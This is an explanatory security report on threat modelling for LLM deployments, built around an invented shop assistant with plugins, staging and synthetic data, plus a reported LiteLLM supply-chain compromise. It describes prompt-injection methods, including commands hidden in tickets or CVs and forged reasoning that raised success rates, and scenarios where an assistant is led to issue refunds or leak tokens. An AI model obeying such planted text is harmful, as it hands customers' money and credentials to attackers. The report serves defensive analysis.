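# Threat topology of LLM deployments: how test environments, plugins, databases and synthetic data connect, and where attackers get in

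## What are the parts of an LLM deployment, and how are they connected?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies that offer one to customers usually surround it with ordinary software that fetches documents, calls other services and keeps records. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as this whole assembly, which may include a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. Such a system has the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as new ones. *Securing the Agent* (2026) traces the growth of these systems from interfaces that turned a prompt into text, to systems that retrieve documents, to models that call outside tools in a loop, with each phase inheriting the security gaps of the one before.

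A threat topology is a map of an LLM deployment's parts and connections that shows where an attacker can enter and what they can reach from there. The term is descriptive and doesn't refer to a standardised method. The closest established equivalents are data-flow diagrams, which show where information goes, and attack graphs, which show what an intruder could take over.

### The example deployment

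The example throughout is an invented online shop that runs a customer-support assistant. The shop has two copies of the assistant. The production copy serves real customers, and the shop runs its final tests on a nearly identical staging copy.

A test starts at the red-team machine, the computer from which authorised testers attack the system. It holds their tools, keys and records of which attacks worked. Their software sends prompts to the test model API, a network interface that returns a model's output.

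In the example, a gateway provides that interface. A gateway is software that passes requests from many applications to the companies that host models, and it holds the keys for those companies' services. *OGX* (2026), which describes an open-source application server, classes gateways as pass-through proxies that translate request formats but do not run tools or keep conversation history. In *LLMoxie* (2026), which describes a system for scientific software development, the gateway layer also authenticates callers, limits their request rates and enforces budgets for each user and team. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that encrypted connections from applications usually end at the gateway, so its operator can see prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses.

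The model runs on a provider's servers, behind the gateway. It can open a database or make a payment only by outputting a request, which the application carries out. The application also assembles each prompt and stores the conversation.

The application acts through plugins, also called tools, which let a model call outside software. Many plugins use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The shop has a ticket plugin, which looks up customer complaints, and a refund plugin, which pays money back.

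A customer database stores orders and tickets. Past tickets are also in a document store, a searchable collection from which the application retrieves text to add to the prompt. Document stores often use a vector database, which finds passages by similarity in meaning. In staging, both collections contain fictional customers. A synthetic data source, a program that generates artificial records resembling real ones, created them from a sample of production tickets. Logs record the system's activity.

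| Part | Staging | Production | Main credential involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Red-team machine | Customers' browsers and phones | Tester's gateway key; customer's login |
| Gateway | Shared gateway, test model API | Shared gateway, production API | Model provider's key |
| Model | Provider's hosted model | The same model | None of its own |
| Application | Staging copy | Production copy | Database passwords, plugin tokens |
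| Ticket plugin | Reads synthetic tickets | Reads real tickets | Ticket-system token |
| Refund plugin | Payment company's test service | Real payments | Payment key |
| Customer database and document store | Synthetic records | Real records | Passwords held by the application |
| Source of records | Synthetic data source | Customers and staff | Read access to production tickets, for the synthetic data source |
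| Logs | Staging log store | Production log store | Write access for the application |

Suppose a tester asks the staging assistant for a refund on a broken kettle.

1. The test software sends the question to the test model API, together with the tester's gateway key.
2. The gateway checks the key and hands the question to the staging application. A tester can also address the bare model, and then the application plays no part.
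3. The application finds a past ticket about a similar kettle in the document store. It joins the shop's instructions, the tester's question and the old ticket into one prompt. The gateway adds the provider's key and forwards the prompt to the model.
4. The model outputs a request to look up the current complaint. The application calls the ticket plugin, which reads the record from the database, and adds the result to the prompt.
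5. The model outputs another request, for a refund of a stated amount. The application calls the refund plugin, which presents its payment key to the payment company's test service.
6. The model produces a reply. The application writes a log entry covering the prompt, both plugin calls and the reply, then returns the reply through the gateway.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical request into eight broadly similar stages. Real systems may skip some of them, or loop through retrieval, model and tools several times before answering.

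### Data connections and authority connections

Some connections in this request carry data, such as the question, the old ticket and the reply. Others carry authority, which means that one part holds a credential that another part accepts. A credential is a key, token or password that proves to a service who is calling and what the caller may do.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the connections in a deployment into two graphs. One shows how authority passes from party to party, and the other shows where content came from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both, because a caller needs permission to use it and because the text it returns is untrusted.

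The old kettle ticket shows why a map needs both data and authority. The ticket's text runs from its author into the document store, then into the prompt and the model. The right to pay refunds runs from the shop's application to the refund plugin, which only that application can call, and on to the payment company. The ticket's author appears only on the data route and the refund plugin only on the authority route, so an analyst needs both to see that a stranger's words can influence a program able to pay out money.

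*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) represents authority as a graph G = (S, R), where S is a set of sources, such as users, calendars and the agent itself, and R ⊆ S × S lists the permitted pairs. For example, R includes (user A, calendar A) but not (user A, calendar B). The agent also has its own pairs, which let it reach resources on behalf of authenticated users. This can cause trouble in the shop, where a customer may read only one account but the application's database password opens all of them. The application therefore has to restrict each request to the right customer's account.

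A credential is also data, and anyone who can read it may be able to use it. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes an exercise in which testers compromised an access token with administrator rights over an organisation's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They used it to list the alerts from a scanner that looks for secrets in code, and the alerts contained the secrets in plain text. The organisation had dealt with many of these secrets, but some still worked. A map therefore needs authority connections leading out of any store of text that contains credentials.

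Each of the established diagrams covers part of an LLM deployment. A data-flow diagram shows external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security Threat Modeling* that such diagrams represent trust relations poorly and do not distinguish between data that a program treats as data and data it treats as code. The lack of that distinction matters a great deal for an LLM, which takes its instructions as text.

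Attack graphs show which parts of a system can control others. In *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), the nodes are machines, accounts and security groups, and an arrow means that the first node can control the second. A desktop computer controls the account of whoever has logged in to it, and that account may control a test computer elsewhere. The graph has no arrow for the influence of text, such as a sentence in a ticket. Topological vulnerability analysis is the closest match in name to threat topology. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) describes it as modelling an infrastructure as a graph and searching for paths from the outside to a chosen target. An LLM threat topology combines these ideas, and ranking the paths it reveals is a further step.

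### Footholds, lateral movement and trust boundaries

A foothold is the first part of a system that an attacker can control or use. MITRE D3FEND's *Initial Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of security terms, lists deceptive emails and weaknesses in public web servers as common ways to gain one. In an LLM deployment, the ability to file a ticket that the assistant will later read may be enough, even without control of a machine.

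An attack path is a sequence of connections from a foothold to something the attacker wants. Moving from one compromised part to another along the path is called lateral movement. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Lateral Movement*, intruders may install their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the network, which may be stealthier. For example, an attacker who takes over the red-team machine can move laterally by copying the tester's gateway key and calling the gateway with it, without exploiting any more software.

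Security engineers use "trust boundary" loosely. Sion and colleagues found it used for different levels of privilege, for assumptions about where the attacker is, and for deployment facts such as which machines share a network. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* adds the separation of parties by some control. This report uses the term for a place where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The shop has trust boundaries between the red-team machine and the gateway, between the gateway and the model provider, and between the document store and the prompt. The last is easy to overlook because the shop owns both the store and the prompt, but customers wrote much of the text in the production store.

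### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker may type it into the chat or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it where the system will pick it up later. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command to approve the application in a CV that a model will score. In the shop, the attacker could hide a command in a ticket. Zhang and colleagues also list tool output as an entry point.

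The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token.

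Developers use tags to mark whether text comes from the user or from a tool. These tags are useful, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows why: a model can infer a text's role from its style even when the tag is different. The researchers wrapped identical text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to the text. When they tagged passages written in the style of a model's own reasoning as user input, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that the passages were the model's reasoning, and 2% that they came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion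 was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Training against known attacks helps, but a model can resist nearly all familiar attacks and still fail against an unfamiliar one. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary commands hidden in a webpage succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. When the same commands came with forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The test used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this particular forgery.

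In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove a limit on what better training can guarantee. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a word like "you" gets the same numbers whether the shop or an attacker wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, a detector that uses only the model's internal representations to tell them apart has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for the two kinds of text. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so perfect detection requires no overlap. For single tokens, the overlap follows from shared vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume it for the richer representations deeper in the network, and measurements by Ye and colleagues make that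 assumption plausible. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention but does not imply that all defences are equally weak.

It also leaves room for a defence, because it does not cover systems in which something outside the model authorises actions. The shop's application could refuse any refund above the recorded price of the order, whatever the model outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cautions that false data can do harm through the values passed to a tool even when the model obeys no planted instruction. For example, a ticket that misstates the price of the kettle could inflate the refund without containing a command. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, concludes that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would not give an attacker. On the map, anything the model can reach through a plugin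 therefore counts as reachable by anyone who can get text into its input.

### Why test environments attract attackers

Both copies of the assistant share these weaknesses, but staging is also attractive to attackers because some of its keys are real. The gateway needs a working provider key to query the model, and the synthetic data source needs read access to production tickets.

Monitoring is also harder on a staging system. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. But the red team regularly produces hostile prompts and failed calls on staging, so an intruder's attempts look routine. Many teams also watch staging less closely because no customer depends on it.

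Software in a staging environment is often unfinished, with access checks still missing or switched off for convenience. Even a well-built staging copy lets an attacker practice. Brauchler notes that attackers who can replicate a model's environment can try out attacks quickly without alerting the victim. A neglected staging system gives them something close to that replica without their having to build it.

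People also set up machines for one occasion and forget them. Dunagan and colleagues describe an administrator who prepares a computer for a technology demonstration before anyone has chosen the presenter. The administrator gives a large existing group privileges on it and later forgets to remove them. Staff who change jobs may also keep their rights over old servers. In the one organisation the researchers analysed in detail, which had several hundred thousand users and machines, an attacker who compromised almost any machine could then compromise many others. Changes that their software proposed cut the number of machines from which an attacker could do this on a large scale by 96%. The study examined an office network in 2009, long before LLM deployments, but test servers still accumulate privileges in the same way.

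## How can the routes open to an attacker be mapped and ranked?

Threat modelling means working out on paper how an attacker could harm a system. Microsoft's training page *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* breaks the work into four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. Analysts can answer the first with a data-flow diagram. A checklist such as STRIDE helps with the second, but it produces a list of separate weaknesses, and an intruder usually has to exploit several in sequence. An attack graph links these weaknesses into routes, which an analyst can then rank to decide what to fix first.

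### Drawing the data-flow diagram

Data-flow diagrams originally showed only external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores and data flows. Security analysts later added trust boundaries, as *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) recounts.

In the shop's diagram, the customers, testers, payment company and model provider are external entities. The gateway, the plugins, the synthetic data source and the two copies of the application are processes. The databases, document stores and logs are data stores. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has students number every element and draw a separate trust boundary between an agent and each tool it calls. By that rule, the ticket plugin and the refund plugin each get their own boundary, even though the shop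 runs both. A plugin that uses MCP may need several elements. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the host application, the model, the MCP server, external data stores and the authorisation server separately. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* also lists each flow in a table, with its two ends and whether it crosses a boundary.

The model is harder to place because how it is drawn depends partly on who controls it. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew a medical assistant with five external entities, 33 flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight trust boundaries. The assistant's model runs on the organisation's own servers, and they drew it as a process because it actively handles input and the organisation controls it. They note that they would have drawn a model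 behind a provider's API as an external entity. The shop uses a provider's API, so its model is an external entity and has fewer STRIDE threats to check than a process would.

Boundaries need as much thought as elements. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines a trust boundary as the change in security assumptions between two sides, rather than the interface where they meet. The shop's application might send one query to its document store and get back a help article written by staff and a ticket written by a stranger. Both cross the same interface, but the ticket deserves less trust.

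According to Microsoft, every flow that crosses a trust boundary needs authentication, authorisation and validation. The shop can handle the first two by checking that the application is connected to the right document store and is allowed to read from it. Validation is harder, because no filter can reliably tell a harmless ticket from one that contains a planted instruction.

The boundaries also determine which flows the analyst examines. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a later paper on the medical assistant, treats flows across a boundary as potential attack paths and assumes that flows within it are secure. If the shop's analyst put the document store and the application inside one boundary, the analysis would omit the planted ticket.

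### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. The initials give it its name.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An intruder calls the gateway with a tester's stolen key |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder alters a past ticket in the document store |
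| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies issuing a refund, and the logs have no record of it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of long prompts uses up the gateway's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than permitted | A customer gets the assistant to refund someone else's order |

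Checking every element for all six threats takes a long time, so many analysts use a shorter version, STRIDE-per-element. Nagaraja and Bahsi use it to check external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They check data stores for the same three threats as data flows, plus repudiation, and processes for all six. For the medical assistant's 49 elements, this cuts the number of checks from 294 to 167.

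That is still a long list, and STRIDE does not rank its entries by importance. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists both problems as known weaknesses of STRIDE, along with its dependence on a good diagram. Analysts once paired STRIDE with a rating scheme called DREAD, but it fell out of favour because the ratings were subjective. *TRACE* also objects that the six types leave out who is acting and whether anyone authorised the action. This matters for the shop because, if a planted ticket leads the model to request a refund, the request reaches the payment company from the right application and with a valid key.

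STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi class it as tampering and found it in two places, on the flow from the user to the web application and at the model itself. They suggest an input filter for the first and further training for the second. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs agents, also splits tampering in two, because an attacker's data can enter where the software builds the prompt or where it loads and calls tools, and different code protects each place. The shop's hosted model is an external entity, which STRIDE-per-element does not check for tampering, so the analyst has to list prompt injection under the flows into the model or under the application.

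A method built on STRIDE can miss prompt injection. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat-modelling methods for AI to a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The study compared the findings with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common risks that security practitioners maintain. Only the STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, but all three missed supply-chain weaknesses, such as a malicious software package, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task requires. The study covers one system and counted only clear matches, so the methods may do better elsewhere. Even so, the shop would need another way to find supply-chain threats.

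*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) argues that the ordinary diagram needs no extension for LLMs or MCP servers, so it keeps the diagram and adds to the checklist. Analysts apply STRIDE to the whole system and eight further prompts to the parts that involve a model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, answers that nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. The over-reliance prompt includes the credentials a model runs with, so it covers some of the excessive agency that the three methods missed. Other prompts, such as bias, are more about the quality of a model's answers than about attackers.

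### Turning the diagram into an attack graph

An attack graph shows how far someone could compromise important machines from a given starting point, according to NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) built graphs of every path an intruder could take through a network and assigned likelihoods to the steps, because counting vulnerabilities is a poor measure of security when intruders combine them.

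To build an attack graph for the shop, the analyst rewrites each STRIDE finding as a step, noting what the attacker needs beforehand and what the step yields. Three findings might read as follows:

1. Tampering with the staging document store. The attacker needs a way to get a ticket into the store and gains text in the assistant's prompt.
2. Information disclosure by the staging application. The attacker needs text in the prompt and gains an access token that a developer left where the assistant can read it.
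3. Spoofing at the production ticket system. The attacker needs the token and gains access to real tickets.

The steps form an attack path because each one gives the attacker what the next one requires. In the graph, nodes represent what the attacker has gained so far, and edges, the arrows between them, represent the steps.

These edges differ from the arrows in the data-flow diagram. A planted instruction travels with the text that flows from the document store to the application. An intruder who takes over the application can go the other way and read or alter the store, so one flow can produce two attack steps. Credentials add edges where the diagram has no flow. The staging application never contacts the production ticket system, but a token that works on both gives an attacker a route between them.

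An attack tree arranges the same steps backwards from a goal, which is at the root. The branches are ways to reach it. At an OR node the attacker needs only one branch to succeed, and at an AND node all of them. An attack-defence tree also shows the countermeasures next to the steps they hinder.

### Scoring attack trees

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals against their medical assistant: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. They scored the trees with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws.

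Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack proper. For prompt injection, the precondition is control over what reaches the model, for example through a hijacked account. The execution step is delivering the malicious prompt. The researchers matched steps with publicly recorded vulnerabilities of a similar kind and borrowed their exploitability scores:

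E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are weights for how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user must take part. A simple attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by a user gets the highest score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

At an OR node the highest score counts, because the attacker will choose the easiest option. At an AND node the lowest score counts, because the attacker must meet every requirement, including the hardest. A whole path gets the lower of its precondition and execution scores. If at least half of the preconditions are complex, the execution step counts as complex too. The analyst accounts for harm only at the end, by adding an impact score for the goal, which is 3.60 for all three goals here.

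The researchers considered five ways to gain control over the model's input. A hijacked user's computer scored 3.89, a hijacked account and a malicious user 2.84 each, interception of the connection 2.22 and a stolen key 2.07. The highest of these scores matches the execution step's 3.89, so the path also scored 3.89. Adding the impact gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10. They then recalculated the score for four sets of fixes, with a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) for each control.

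| Fixes | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

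Protecting users' computers helped only a little, because an attacker could still hijack an account. Human approval for high-impact actions did not improve the score once the preconditions were hard to meet, though Nagaraja and Bahsi still value it as a last safeguard. Logging and alerts also leave the score unchanged, because they limit the damage but don't make a single successful attack harder.

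Without fixes, 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they assumed attackers on the network, no defences and the same level of harm for every goal. They present the scores mainly as a tool for ranking and comparison, but with so many ties, the scores are little help in choosing which branch to tackle first and are more useful for assessing fixes.

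The rules for combining scores have limits too. An OR node takes the score of its easiest option, so closing one of two equally easy routes doesn't change the score. Only the hardest step counts along a path, so five steps that each score 3.89 are rated no harder than one. The calculation also leaves out lateral movement into external systems, so the shop would have to treat staging and production as one system to score a route between them.

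### Comparing whole deployments

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* takes a broader view and describes a deployment by six components:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, C is how the application builds the model's context, D is the data it can access, T is its tools, A is its authority, and H is human oversight and incident response. The shop's staging and production copies differ mainly in their data and tools, which make staging look much safer. The analyst can trust that comparison only after also listing, under authority, any staging credential that works in production.

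The survey then gives a priority score, R = f(E, F, I, D, O). Here E is exposure, F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences (not the data, as in the first formula) and O is observability, meaning whether the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The survey doesn't specify the function f, so the formula is effectively a list of things to consider. It rates a public chatbot without tools as a medium priority, and an assistant that searches private documents or an agent that handles email as high. The most urgent cases combine untrusted content, private data and external actions, as the shop's production assistant does. These ratings help a company decide which deployment to examine first, but not which of two routes into the same deployment to close.

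### A worked example with invented probabilities

Analysts can compare routes by the probability that an attacker completes each one. This is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose the shop's staging environment holds a ticket-system token that also works in production. An attacker could get the token by three routes. All the probabilities here are invented, and each is one attacker's chance of success within a year.

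| Route to the token | First step | Second step | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed gateway | Get into a gateway open to the internet: 0.3 | Find the token from there: 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Planted document | Get a ticket into the staging document store: 0.5 | Make the assistant reveal the token: 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Malicious package | Get a developer to install it: 0.1 | Have its code read the token: 0.8 | 0.08 |

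If the routes are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.92. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.374.

Production might still reject the token, for example because it only accepts connections from certain machines. If the token works there with probability 0.4, the attacker reaches production with probability 0.374 × 0.4 = 0.150.

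The three full paths to production (0.06, 0.08 and 0.032) are not independent, because they share their last step. If production rejects the token, finding the same token by a second route does not help. Combining the paths as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.968 = 0.163, which is too high.

Suppose the shop has time for one fix. It could screen incoming tickets more carefully, halving the probability of the first step in the planted-document route from 0.5 to 0.25. The probability of reaching production would then fall from 0.150 to 0.118. Or it could give staging its own token. With a small allowance for mistakes, the probability that a staging token works in production would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the probability of reaching production would fall to 0.374 × 0.04 = 0.015.

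The second fix does far more because the token is a choke point, a step that many or all of the routes have to pass through. The first fix weakens only the most likely of the three routes. Choke points are easier to spot in a graph, where several paths meet at them, than in a list of threats, where the shared token would be one entry among many.

The rules that Nagaraja and Bahsi use would also favour the token fix, but they can undervalue other improvements. If the shop closed the exposed gateway completely, the probability of reaching production would fall from 0.150 to 0.106. Under a rule that counts only the easiest route, the result would not change, because the planted document would still be available.

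### What if the probabilities are wrong?

No one at the shop can know that an attacker has a 40% chance of making the assistant reveal a token, so that number is a guess. Nagaraja and Bahsi base such guesses on public scores for known vulnerabilities, but someone still has to judge which known vulnerability resembles each step of the attack.

Attackers also adapt, so even a measured probability may not stay accurate. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested raised the success rate of hidden commands from 2% or less against most models to as much as 70%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.4, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. A probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated attacker and period.

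An analyst can respond by asking whether the ranking of the fixes survives when the numbers change. Take the second step of the planted-document route, and let it range from 0.02 to 0.7, roughly the spread that Ye and colleagues found:

| Chance that the assistant reveals the token | No fix | Halve the first step of the document route | Separate the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
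| 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.020 |

The probability of reaching production more than doubles from top to bottom, but separating the tokens is always the better fix. It reduces the total by nine-tenths, while halving one step of one independent route can never reduce it by more than half. The shop can therefore choose this fix confidently without knowing the probabilities of the three routes.

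The assumption that the routes are independent may also be wrong, since an attacker skilled enough for one may be skilled enough for the others. The probability of reaching production would be 0.080 if the likeliest route succeeded whenever either of the other two did, and 0.172 if no two routes ever succeeded together. Separating the tokens is the better fix in both cases.

Other comparisons are less clear. Suppose the shop can't separate the tokens and has to choose between halving the first step of the gateway route and halving that of the document route. With the original numbers, the results are 0.128 and 0.118, so the document route seems the better target, but the order reverses if the assistant's chance of revealing the token is below 0.3. The plausible range for that chance includes values on both sides of 0.3, so the analysis can't settle the question. It does show that this chance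 is the number to find out, which helps the shop choose what to test.

Trying different values for the three original routes cannot reveal the effect of a route missing from the graph. Suppose the analyst overlooked a direct route in which a customer files a malicious ticket with the production assistant and needs no token. If this succeeds with probability 0.10, independently of the other routes, the attacker's overall chance of getting into production is 0.235 before any fix and 0.113 after the shop separates the tokens. Attackers who can no longer use the token may put more effort into the direct route. If that raises its probability to 0.20, the overall chance rises back to 0.212, erasing most of the fix's benefit.

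After each important fix, the analyst has to look for new routes and recalculate the ranking, taking into account how attackers are likely to respond. It is hard to know when the map is complete enough. In *ThreMoLIA*, a proposal for generating threat models with an LLM, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) found no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model and planned to develop one.

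## How can attackers use the machines that run security tests?

A red-team machine is an attractive place to start an attack because of what it holds and because it runs a lot of software the testers did not write.

### What a red-team machine holds

| Contents | Example in the shop | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model keys | The tester's gateway key; on many machines, a provider's key as well | Free use of models, and a route to the gateway |
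| Unpublished flaws | A report that the refund plugin accepts another customer's order number | A way into production until the shop fixes the flaw |
| Working attack prompts | A ticket that made the assistant request a refund | Less trial and error, perhaps also against other companies that use the same model |
| Captured outputs | Replies, plugin results and logs from past tests | Any credentials, internal instructions or personal data in them |
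| Third-party packages | Testing tools and the libraries they depend on | A way into the machine, for someone who can tamper with a package |

Keys are the easiest of these to turn into money. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* summarises research by the security group Unit 42, which found that criminals feed stolen AI keys into grey-market services within minutes. One victim faced charges of nearly $1 million before stopping the traffic. Small teams are targets too. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid $180 a month, until a stolen key ran up $82,000 in charges in two days.

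The other contents are harder to value. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts its data and keys into four levels of sensitivity. The lowest level is published data. The second covers keys for public models and unpublished results about those models. The third includes keys for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards, as well as outputs that show a model's hidden reasoning. The highest is confidential business information, such as how a developer trains its models. The shop's gateway key would rank low on this scale. The shop's list of unfixed flaws needs more protection, because a thief could use it against production without repeating the testers' work.

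Captured outputs can be more sensitive than their owner believes. In May 2026, a bug in the query tool of METR's public transcript viewer could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data. METR had meant the underlying database to cover only non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some transcripts from sensitive ones. Attackers searching METR's systems for openings probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher later reported it.

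### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and Python package that lets a program call more than 100 model services in one format, which is useful to testers who want to run the same attacks on several models. On 21 October 2026, its developers' release system published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials.

The attack began with a mistake almost five months earlier. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 27 May a configuration file was added to one of the project's public code repositories. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

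The Agent Platform needed a token to propose changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. It held one belonging to an owner of the whole GitHub organisation, although the team could have created a service account with narrow rights. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a further check before sensitive actions.

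The attacker then added code to internal repositories that made LiteLLM's automated build system expose its secrets. These included similar tokens from two engineers and gave access to several internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to model providers.

To publish malware under LiteLLM's name, the attacker had to change where the release system fetched its code. A proposal to do so was not approved, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway. A release would normally also have needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the team had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used an owner's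 token to remove the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used separate identities to leave less conspicuous traces in the logs.

The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's team noticed shortly before 13:00 and froze the release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, by 13:23. It took until 14:20 to remove the container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

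Wang reports no exploited software flaw. On an attack graph, the path would run from one credential to the next, and revoking the master key in May would have blocked it at the first step.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package installed files that Python loads every time it starts, so the malware ran even alongside programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, secrets from build systems, tokens for AI tools and passwords saved in browsers. On a LiteLLM server, it also took the keys for model providers from the database. It encrypted all this and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Every hour, a second component running in the background looked up a server's address in a file on GitHub, repeated the theft, and downloaded and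 ran new code from that server.

None of these files were in LiteLLM's public source code, so a tester who read that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours that the package was on PyPI. The number of victims is uncertain, because an automated system may download the same package many times. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the attack. However, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use, which shows that the malware had captured real credentials.

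### Why automatic installation is a risk

A Python program usually depends on other people's packages, which have their own dependencies. If a dependency list names a package without a version number, the installer normally fetches the newest suitable release. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean developer forum post about a supply-chain attack, warns anyone who installed LiteLLM this way between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC to assume the malware affected them.

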